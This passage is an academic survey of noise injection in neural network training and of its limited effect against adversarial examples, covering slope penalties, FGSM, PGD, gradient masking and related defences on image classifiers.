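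Murray and Edwards also predicted that weight noise would push hidden units with S-shaped activation functions towards fully on or fully off, where the function is nearly flat, so small changes in the input hardly affect the unit's output.

Murray and Edwards tested the predictions on two tasks, recognising the 26 letters from 5 by 5 black-and-white patterns and deciding whether a 16 by 16 patch of a face photograph showed an eye. They trained 35 networks per task at each noise level, with $\Delta_j$ drawn uniformly from a range of up to ±40%, and reduced the noise to 1% as training converged. When they then deleted up to a quarter of the weights at random, performance fell more gradually in the networks trained with noise. This test used the training patterns, so it measures how well a damaged network keeps what it learned. On unseen faces, accuracy rose from 67.9% without noise to 70.4%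 at 10% and 20% noise, 72.5% at 30% and 75.4% at 40%. They admit that their expansion is not quantitatively valid at the top of this noise range.

Weight noise of up to about 30% also shortened training on the letter task, on average over 1,000 random starting points for each noise level. Above that, training became chaotic. The paper attributes the speed-up to the curvature term, which can lower the error in promising regions of weight space while the network's mistakes are still large.

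The letter networks also coped better with Gaussian noise in their inputs, so some of the robustness to weight noise carried over, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this. Murray and Edwards point out that noise on one input reaches all the connections leaving that input together, whereas weight noise is independent on each connection. For example, if an output averages 100 hidden units that each compute $3x$, then at $x = 1$, independent errors of 10% on the hidden weights move the output by about 0.03, compared with 0.3 for a single unit. Input noise of 0.1 moves the output by about 0.3 in both cases, because all the units receive the same noisy input. Redundancy therefore protects against faulty weights without reducing the input gradient, which an attacker uses.

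According to Jim, Horne and Giles, Séquin and Clay disabled whole hidden units at random during training and found that the networks tolerated unit failures better. Dropout, which became a standard way to reduce overfitting two decades later, uses much the same procedure.

### Noise at every hidden layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for Gaussian noise added at the input and at every hidden layer, but not at the output. Let $h_k$ be the values at layer $k$, with $h_0 = x$, and let $\tilde h_k$ be their noisy versions. Each layer applies its weights $W_k$ and its response function $\phi$ to the noisy values from below, and then receives noise of its own:

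$$\tilde h_k = \phi(W_k \tilde h_{k-1}) + \xi_k.$$

The noise at the output is therefore a mixture of noise from all the earlier layers, each contribution having passed through the layers above it. If the noise is small, passing through a layer amounts to multiplying by that layer's slopes. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the values at layer $k$. The total output noise is then approximately $\sum_k J_k \xi_k$. The noise vectors are independent, so their variances add, and for squared error the penalty is

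$$R = \frac12\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \sigma_k^2\, \|J_k\|_F^2\right].$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the noise level at layer $k$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\|J_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_k$. The term with $k = 0$ is Bishop's slope penalty. For cross-entropy, each output's squared slopes are also multiplied by the factor $p(1-p)$ from the two-class case, with $p$ now the probability the network gives to that output's class.

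The formula leaves out terms with higher derivatives. Camuto and colleagues compared its value with that of the omitted terms, using 250 random initialisations of a six-layer network and noise variances from 0.1 to 4. The formula's value was larger in every case, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. Wide networks behave almost linearly early in training, so this is an easier test for the formula than one on fully trained networks would be.

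The penalty suppresses rapidly varying components because rapid variation requires steep slopes. The component $a \sin(\omega x)$ has an average squared slope of $a^2\omega^2/2$, so a ripple of the same height but ten times the frequency gets a hundred times the penalty. Camuto and colleagues prove a general version of this result using the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. They also trained networks on a curve made of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 at each layer learned smoother curves with weaker high frequencies. Those frequencies were part of the target, so the smoothing removed some signal along with the overfitting.

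The penalty falls most heavily on the layers near the output because, by the chain rule, the slopes of layer $k$ appear in $k$ terms, $J_0$ through $J_{k-1}$. In the sine-wave networks trained with noise, the size of the active weights fell from layer to layer towards the output, a pattern absent from the networks trained without noise.

A network can also avoid part of this penalty by rescaling its weights. For example, three linear layers with one unit each and weights 2, 3 and 0.5 compute $3x$. The slopes of the output with respect to the input and the two hidden layers are 3, 1.5 and 0.5. With $\sigma_k = 0.1$ throughout, the penalty is 0.0575, of which the hidden layers contribute 0.0125. If the weights change to 20, 3 and 0.05, the network still computes $3x$, but the hidden layers' contribution drops to 0.000125 because the noise is now tiny relative to the hidden values. The same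 rescaling works for ReLU networks. Unless something else keeps the early weights from growing, only the noise at the input still penalizes the input gradient.

This escape evidently did not undo the benefit in the networks that Camuto and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), networks with noise at all layers had smaller input slopes than networks with noise at the input only. They also lost accuracy more slowly as the Gaussian noise added to the images grew stronger. They were better calibrated than ordinary networks too, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

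Camuto and colleagues infer that such networks keep their decision boundaries further from the data. They use a first-order bound on the distance to the boundary,

$$M(x) \ge \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J_0\|_F},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the correct class and the runner-up. A small Jacobian is not enough to show this, however. Halving every score halves the top and the bottom of the fraction and moves no boundary, and the noisy networks did make less confident predictions. The accuracy test is better evidence, since rescaling the scores can't change an answer, but it used random noise. The paper contains no adversarial attack.

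### The bias from hidden-unit noise

The penalty $R$ describes the average effect of the noise. Each training step uses particular random draws, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, found that this difference is far from Gaussian, with frequent extreme values and a skew in one direction, even though the injected noise is Gaussian.

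The extreme values arise because a weight's gradient is the product of two noisy quantities, its input and the error signal passed back to it. The product of two independent standard normal variables has variance 1, the same as a single one, but its absolute value exceeds 4 roughly a hundred times as often. The skew comes from the activation functions. When Camuto and colleagues replaced them with linear ones, the skew disappeared but the extreme values remained.

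Skewed noise can hold the weights away from the minimum that training is supposed to find. Camuto and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has two valleys. Under mildly heavy-tailed noise, the weight spends most of its time slightly off the bottom of a valley, but under very heavy-tailed and skewed noise, it settles far from either bottom. They model the noise with stable distributions, some of which have infinite variance. The model can't be literally right for additive noise, since their theorem bounds every moment of the gradient noise for a single example, but it fits what happens in training.

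They tested this by averaging the loss over several noise draws at each step. On the sine-wave task, networks trained with 16 draws reached a lower training loss than networks trained with one. When they added gradient noise from a fitted stable distribution to the 16-draw runs, the training curves matched those of ordinary one-draw training. Fitted Gaussian noise harmed training less, so the shape of the noise matters as well as its size. On held-out images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, convolutional networks trained with the explicit penalty consistently had a lower loss than those trained with the noise itself. Bishop preferred the explicit penalty because it saved computation, and this lower loss is a second reason to prefer it for hidden layers. These experiments measured loss, so they do not show whether the bias moves decision boundaries closer to the data.

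### Noise shaped by the changes it should resist

All the hidden-layer noise so far was independent from unit to unit. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise works better if it moves the units together, in the way that real changes to an image move them. They used a small convolutional network with six layers, three convolutional and three fully connected, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28 by 28 images of clothing in ten classes. Their method has four steps:

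1. Train the network normally.
2. Feed it clean and altered versions of the training images, and record how the values at one chosen layer differ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of those differences, which gives the variance of each unit and the extent to which each pair of units moves together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance at the chosen layer, freeze the weights up to that layer, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

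One study compared noise that uses the full covariance matrix with two simpler kinds. Diagonal noise keeps each unit's variance but drops the correlations, and unstructured noise gives every unit the same variance. All three were scaled to the same average variance per unit. Suppose an attack usually raises two units together, with variance 1 each and covariance 0.9. Full-covariance noise then has variance 1.9 along the direction where both units rise, but only 0.1 along the direction where one rises and the other falls. Diagonal noise has variance 1 in both directions. Full-covariance noise is meant to be large where the network needs a wide margin and small elsewhere, to avoid blurring the classes.

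The main attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, with noise at the second layer and a variance of 2 per unit, accuracy was 0.54 with the full covariance, 0.37 with diagonal noise and 0.26 with unstructured noise. With noise at the first layer instead, diagonal noise reached 0.56, unstructured noise 0.50 and the full covariance 0.49. The best of the six results therefore came from noise with no correlations between units. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks may target individual units at the first layer, but they did not test this.

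At stronger settings, with noise at the second layer, the results depend heavily on the type of change. The networks tested against attacks with $\epsilon = 0.16$ have a noise variance of 2 per unit, while those tested on natural changes have a variance of 0.5.

| Change to the image | Full covariance | Diagonal | Unstructured | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
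| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square attack (uses no gradients) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For blur and rotation, uncorrelated noise did not help, but noise with correlations matched to the change doubled the accuracy. Noise shaped by one natural change gave little or no protection against most others. The covariances for random noise and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) were partly interchangeable, as were those for brightness and snow, but rotation, motion blur and blocked-out patches each needed their own. A designer would therefore have to know in advance how the images will be degraded.

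Adversarial changes transferred much better. Covariances from FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD worked nearly equally well, and a covariance from ordinary Gaussian noise in the images worked about as well as one from attacks. Against AutoPGD, the Gaussian covariance gave 0.69 instead of 0.72 at $\epsilon = 0.04$, and 0.33 instead of 0.25 at $\epsilon = 0.18$. A defender can therefore find useful directions for the hidden noise without making adversarial examples.

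Accuracy on clean images, however, falls significantly as the noise gets stronger. Preble and colleagues take this loss as a sign that they haven't found the ideal shape. The best noise strength also depends on the threat. Raising the variance from 0.5 to 2 per unit improved accuracy under AutoPGD at $\epsilon = 0.10$ from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered it under moderate motion blur from 0.70 to 0.64.

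More seriously, the reported accuracies under attack may be too high because of gradient masking. A network with internal noise gives a different gradient on every run, so a competent attacker averages the gradient over many runs before each step. Preble and colleagues do not report that their attacks did this. The comparison between noise shapes is also uncertain, because one shape may scramble the gradient more than another.

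Even on these figures, the method protected less well than adversarial training. Against PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$, an adversarially trained network scored 0.74 and the full-covariance network 0.57. Plain Gaussian noise on the inputs also generally protected better than the method against weak and moderate attacks. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. They repeated part of the study with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with four runs per setting, and the full covariance again helped at the best noise strength for each attack.

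### Gradient noise and private training

Noise can also be added after the gradient calculation, before the weight update. Jim and colleagues mention an early example by Mpitsos and Burton, who added noise to the weight updates, adjusted its size according to the output error, and got faster learning.

Gradient noise acts differently from weight noise. Take a single weight in a valley where the loss is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, with $h$ measuring how sharply the valley curves. Weight noise with standard deviation $\tau$ adds $\tfrac12 h\tau^2$ to the average loss, which penalises sharp valleys. Gradient noise with standard deviation $s$ makes the weight jitter around the bottom, and for a small learning rate $\eta$ the jitter adds about $\eta s^2/4$, whatever $h$ is. Gradient noise can still throw a weight out of a narrow valley into a wider one, but it doesn't directly penalise sharpness, and it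 doesn't involve the input.

Gradient noise is now used mainly for privacy. Differentially private training limits how much any one training example can influence the finished network, so that nobody can learn much about a person's data from the weights. The usual method computes a separate gradient for each example and clips any longer than a limit $C$ down to that length. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every coordinate, and divides by the number of examples in the batch. The noise multiplier $z$ sets the strength of the protection.

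The noise can be larger than the gradient it is added to. With clipping norm $C = 1$, noise multiplier $z = 1$, a batch of 256 examples and a network of a million weights, the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.004. The whole noise vector has length about $0.004 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4$, while the averaged clipped gradient can't be longer than 1. Training still makes progress because the noise partly cancels over many steps.

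Clipping also changes the average gradient, and this effect does not cancel out. Suppose three examples give gradients of 4, −1 and −1 for one weight. Their average is 0.67. Clipping at 1 changes them to 1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.33, so the update reverses direction. Any change in adversarial vulnerability after private training could therefore come from the clipping as easily as from the noise.

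Experimental results conflict on whether there is such a change. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) attacked private and ordinary networks in several ways and found the private ones less robust. They also found that badly chosen clipping and noise settings can cause gradient masking, which makes a private network look safer than it is. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Zhang and Bu (2022) found that private networks can be as robust as ordinary ones, and sometimes more robust, if the settings are well chosen and the network has first trained on public data. These results are compatible if the harm comes from particular settings rather than from privacy itself. Neither paper gives a reason to expect that gradient noise by itself protects against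 attack.

### Noise from the hardware itself

Murray and Edwards had analogue chips in mind, and such chips are again the main reason to train with noisy weights and hidden units. An analogue accelerator multiplies and adds by letting electric charge build up or light waves interfere, which can use orders of magnitude less energy than digital arithmetic. But the results are noisy, and the errors vary from chip to chip and drift with temperature.

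*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes several studies of how to make networks tolerate hardware noise. One method, Walking Noise, injects noise into one layer at a time to find which layers are most sensitive to it. A comparison of ways to make networks more robust found that training with noise worked best, but only if the training noise had the same characteristics as the noise on the device. Because a chip's noise can change as it warms up, Klein and his collaborators developed a method that varies the noise level during training to keep the network's performance stable.

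Another project used the noise instead of treating it as a fault. Bayesian neural networks use random weights to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. On a digital computer, they have to run many times with different random numbers. Klein describes an optical prototype in which fluctuations in the light supply the randomness directly.

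## Why training with noise did not prevent adversarial examples

It seems reasonable to expect a classifier that copes with strong random noise to cope with any much weaker disturbance. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues tested the same networks on both strong random noise and much weaker adversarial disturbances.

### The comparison with random noise in 2013

To approximate the smallest change $r$ that gives an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$, they minimised

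$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x + r,\, l).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the wrong label, so lowering it moves the network's answer towards $l$, while the other term keeps the change small. They also searched over values of $c$, because the optimiser changes the image too little to change the label if $c$ is too large, and more than it has to if $c$ is too small. The optimiser, L-BFGS, is a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. On a neural network it can stop at a local minimum, so the true smallest change may be smaller than the one it finds.

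Szegedy and colleagues measure the size of a change to an image as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 length divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore has size $\sigma$. They tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on its own training images. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused a 100% error rate. The L2 length was about 1.6 for the adversarial changes and about 8.4 for the stronger noise.

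The same comparison on test images used three networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training set. Noise of size 0.06 gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, while adversarial changes of about the same size gave an error rate of 100%.

The paper also shows digits under noise so heavy that people can hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% of these correctly. The final version gives the standard deviation of that noise as 1. Some summaries give it as 0.1, including the 2014 slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. The smaller figure doesn't fit the paper's results, in which noise of 0.1 caused an error rate of at most 18.3% in any of six classifiers.

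These experiments used noise only for testing, so they show that a network can tolerate noise and still be vulnerable to attack, but not whether training on noise would have helped. Szegedy and colleagues doubted that random distortions would be efficient, because training draws them from the same distribution throughout, without adapting them to the network's current weaknesses.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. The paper did not explain how training would produce such a pattern.

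### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which needs no pockets. Take a linear classifier with the score $w \cdot x + b$. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. FGSM changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts, so the contributions of all the pixels have the same sign and add up to

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \,\|w\|_1.$$

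With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, this is $0.25 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 9.8$.

Now choose the sign for each pixel by tossing a coin. The changes are exactly as large as before, in both L2 and L-infinity, but most of the contributions cancel. The score moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \epsilon\,\|w\|_2.$$

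If all the weights have size 0.05, this is $0.25 \times 0.05 \times 28 = 0.35$. The chosen change moves the score $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as far as the typical random one. If the weights vary in size, the ratio is a little lower, about 22 for normally distributed weights. An attack with an L2 limit moves the image straight along $w$, which changes the score exactly $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as typical random noise of the same length, for any weights.

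Suppose the clean image has a score of 3 in favour of the right class. FGSM can change the answer with $\epsilon = 0.077$, but coin-toss noise, even with $\epsilon = 0.25$, would change it only on a draw more than eight standard deviations from the mean, which practically never happens.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, are too close to linear to resist adversarial perturbations. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because networks of nearly linear parts are easy to train. FGSM uses a single gradient, so it would fail if the network's slopes changed completely within a short distance. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of images and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a network's scores as they moved an image further along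 the FGSM direction. The scores followed long straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, so the adversarial examples do not seem to be confined to tiny pockets.

Damage from FGSM normally grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ before training. It would grow in proportion to $n$ if weight size were fixed, but networks with more inputs normally start with smaller weights, of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the scores in the same range. For $\epsilon = 0.25$ and weights of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, FGSM moves a single unit's output by 7 with 784 inputs and by 97 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Random noise moves it by about 0.25 in both cases. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) made this correction for weight size and proved the $\sqrt{n}$ growth for a wide class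 of deep ReLU networks before training. In the paper's experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary training and after PGD training, but faded under stronger regularisation.

### Training on noise of the same size as the attack

On average, a random change has no component along any fixed direction, so in a linear model about half of all noise draws raise the score of the correct class and make the example easier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that noise would be a very inefficient defence, and tested this by training maxout networks on MNIST with two kinds of noise. One added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at random in each pixel, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The researchers then attacked the networks with FGSM.

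| Training | Errors on FGSM examples | Average confidence on those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random plus or minus $\epsilon$ | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The plus-or-minus noise had the same L2 and L-infinity size as the attack, yet it lowered the error rate by only three percentage points. With uniform noise, the error rate rose by one point. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting weights.

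Goodfellow and colleagues found the same limit with images of pure noise. An ordinary maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. Training removed these errors completely, but changing a noise image by a single gradient step was enough to cause an error again.

These results all date from 2014, and FGSM is a weak attack by later standards. The adversarial training also used examples made with the same single step, which makes the result in the last row of the table look better than it should. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got round this kind of training by randomising the attack or by transferring adversarial examples from other models. So the 17.9% is not a reliable estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The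 results for noise training are more reliable, because those networks already failed against the weak attack, and a stronger one could only find more errors.

### Average and worst-case penalties

The effect on training is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

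With squared error, input noise adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss, which is Bishop's slope penalty for a linear model. With logistic loss, small noise adds approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\, p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability on the correct class. The worst change within an L-infinity limit $\epsilon$ lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training minimises

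$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

This holds exactly for a linear model. If the attack has an L2 limit instead, $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$.

The difference between the norms matters when a classifier relies on many small weights. A classifier with a single weight of 1.4 and one with 784 weights of 0.05 both have an L2 norm of 1.4, so Gaussian noise disturbs their scores equally. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ moves the first classifier's score by 0.35 and the second's by 9.8, but with squared error, noise training penalizes both equally and so does not favor the safer one.

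The two penalties differ just as much in strength. Suppose the classifier with 784 weights has a margin of 5 on some image, which gives a clean loss of 0.0067. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ raises the average loss only to about 0.0071, because it moves the score by about 0.35, which is small compared with the margin. The worst change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ lowers the score by 9.8 and raises the loss to 4.8. Once the margins are several times 0.35, noise training has almost no further effect on the weights, whereas adversarial training continues to change them until the margins are well above 9.8.

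An attack with an L2 limit of $\epsilon$ can change the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel typically changes it by $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so the noise matches the attack only when $\sigma$ is about as large as $\epsilon$. The adversarial changes in Szegedy's experiment had an L2 length of about 1.6, so matching them would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on every pixel. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the digits.

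The formula for adversarial training resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training instead subtracts the norm from the margin, so its effect fades when the margin is large enough. The weight decay penalty remains even then. On their maxout networks, adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.25$ worked well, while L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with a training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve generalisation.

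### Denoisers and a contractive penalty

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried several ways of using noise against attacks on MNIST. At first they assumed that adversarial examples sit in small blind spots, so that random noise would push an image back out. They added Gaussian noise to existing adversarial examples and averaged the network's predictions over 20 runs. For a convolutional network, noise of 0.1 at the input and in every hidden layer recovered just over 35% of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Blurring recovered more than half but raised the clean error from 0.9% to 4.0%. They concluded that the blind spots are fairly large.

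A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged images, seemed to work far better. Gu and Rigazio placed one in front of the classifier. Even when trained only on Gaussian noise of 0.1, it cut the error on existing adversarial examples from almost 100% to between 4.9% and 11.5%, depending on the classifier.

A denoiser that repairs existing adversarial examples can make the system more vulnerable to new ones, because an attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. When the denoiser was an autoencoder trained on adversarial examples, new attacks on the combined network needed smaller changes than attacks on the classifier alone. For the convolutional network, the average size of the change fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the denoiser trained on Gaussian noise.

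They then changed the training of the classifier itself and added a contractive penalty, which discourages each layer from amplifying changes in its input:

$$\sum_j \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F.$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector of values at layer $j$, and $\lambda_j$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the slopes of the whole network would have been more direct, but they considered that it would take too much computation. They compared the penalty with noise training on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

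| Training | Errors on clean test images | Average size of the adversarial change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 on the input | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 on input and hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Penalty and input noise | 2.2% | 0.108 |

The change needed for the attack to succeed grew by about 9% with input noise, 17% with the penalty, and 24% with both, but the attack still succeeded on essentially every image. The paper's formula for the size of the change lacks a square root, but the reported values look like root-mean-square changes. If they are mean squares, the length of the change grew by about half these percentages.

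This small benefit from noise is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment. An FGSM change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ is more than twice as large as any size in the table, so networks that differ by 10% or 20% would all fail against it. The gains may also be smaller than they look, because a better optimiser might have found smaller changes. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers introduced many stronger attacks after Gu and Rigazio's work.

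### Setting the strength of a slope penalty directly

Even if noise training acts as a slope penalty, it hardly helps, because strengthening the penalty means raising $\sigma$, which ruins the images. An explicit slope penalty does help, because a designer can make it strong while leaving the images clean.

The method that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested comes from Drucker and LeCun, who introduced it in the early 1990s to improve generalisation. They called it double backpropagation, because the training program computes the input gradient by backpropagation and then works backwards again to find how the weights affect that gradient. In the cross-entropy version, training minimises

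$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

This penalty applies to the slope of the loss, whereas Bishop's applies to the slope of the output. For two classes, the squared slope of the loss is $(1-p)^2$ times the squared slope of the score, while the noise penalty uses a factor of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ these factors are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The double backpropagation penalty therefore shrinks even faster as the network becomes confident, and $\lambda$ has to be large to compensate.

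Ross and Doshi-Velez trained convolutional networks on MNIST, house numbers and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. From the values of $\lambda$ that kept accuracy on clean images at 97% or more of its normal level, they chose the one that did best on FGSM examples transferred from other networks. The resulting networks resisted these transferred examples well. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.3$ sometimes did slightly better on perturbations up to that size, but the slope penalty generally did better on larger ones. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against both kinds of attack.

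A small gradient can be misleading if it comes only from extreme confidence. Ross and Doshi-Velez found a clear case in defensive distillation, which divides the network's scores by a constant (50 in their tests) during training but not afterwards. The trained network's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that its gradients can round to zero in the computer's arithmetic. FGSM then left the images unchanged and appeared to fail, but adversarial examples made on other networks fooled the distilled network as easily as an undefended one.

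The slope penalty had a different effect. Adversarial examples made on the penalised networks also fooled all the other networks, which suggests that the penalised networks' gradients carried real information. When attacks pushed these networks towards a particular wrong digit, the altered image often looked like that digit to a person, so it is doubtful whether the network was making a mistake in those cases.

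Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connected slope penalties with adversarial training. For a small enough limit $\epsilon$, the loss is roughly linear around the image, and the worst change raises it by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$. The norm depends on the attack: $q = 1$ for an L-infinity limit and $q = 2$ for an L2 limit. If half the training examples are clean and half are adversarial, the average loss is

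$$\tfrac12\big(L + L + \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q\big) = L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q.$$

FGSM training therefore acts approximately as an L1 penalty on the input gradient. Training on L2 attacks penalizes the gradient's L2 norm, which double backpropagation squares. Both penalties are proportional to $\epsilon$ and to the size of the gradient, whereas Bishop's penalty for training with noise is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and to the squared size of the gradient.

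In their experiments, the average size of the input gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was. Gradient penalties also gave some protection against attacks with many steps, and a penalty designed for one norm helped against attacks in another. However, training after the loss had stopped falling could still add a little accuracy, but it severely reduced robustness. The gradients were also much smaller on the training images than on the test images. A network can evidently learn to have small gradients around the images it has seen without having them around new ones, much as Bishop's penalty allows large gradients between the data points.

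### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that high dimension does not by itself make a linear classifier vulnerable. If an image has more pixels, an attacker can move the score further, but the score itself also grows, so the attack need not become easier. They trained one linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. An attack needed an L2 length of 4.6 to fool the first classifier on 99% of the test images, and 31 to fool the second. That is a change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

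They also constructed two classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random pixels in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also be unsure of the class of the resulting image.

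In both examples, a chosen change still moves the score much further than a random change of the same size. Enlarging the digits multiplies the number of pixels by 51. With weights of the same size, the score and the effect of FGSM both grow by a factor of about 51, while the effect of independent noise grows by a factor of only about 7. The classifier therefore tolerates more noise but is no more resistant to attack. In the black-and-white problem, FGSM moves the score about 70 times as far as coin-toss noise of the same size, although neither can fool the classifier at $\epsilon = 0.25$. High dimension explains why random noise is a poor test for vulnerability, but not why a particular classifier is vulnerable.

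Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary, and so come very close to the data, without changing the classification of many images. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

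Training with noise can undo some of this tilting, because noise spreads the data in every direction. Suppose one class lies at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(-1, 0)$, with almost no variation in the second coordinate. The boundary $x_1 + 10x_2 = 0$ separates them perfectly but passes within 0.1 of each. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ in each coordinate would push about 16% of the copies across the boundary, so training would straighten it. Noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ would almost never push a copy across. But if these are two of 784 coordinates, noise vectors with $\sigma = 0.02$ have a length of about 0.56, more than five times the distance to the boundary. Training with noise therefore removes the most extreme tilts but can still leave adversarial examples much closer to the data than the noisy copies are. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation reduced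 the tilt, which is consistent with this explanation.

A later objection is that networks are not linear between an image and its FGSM version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method that finds every point along a given straight line where a ReLU network passes from one linear region to another. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the median line towards an FGSM example crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a random line of the same length. For about a quarter of the images, the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one.

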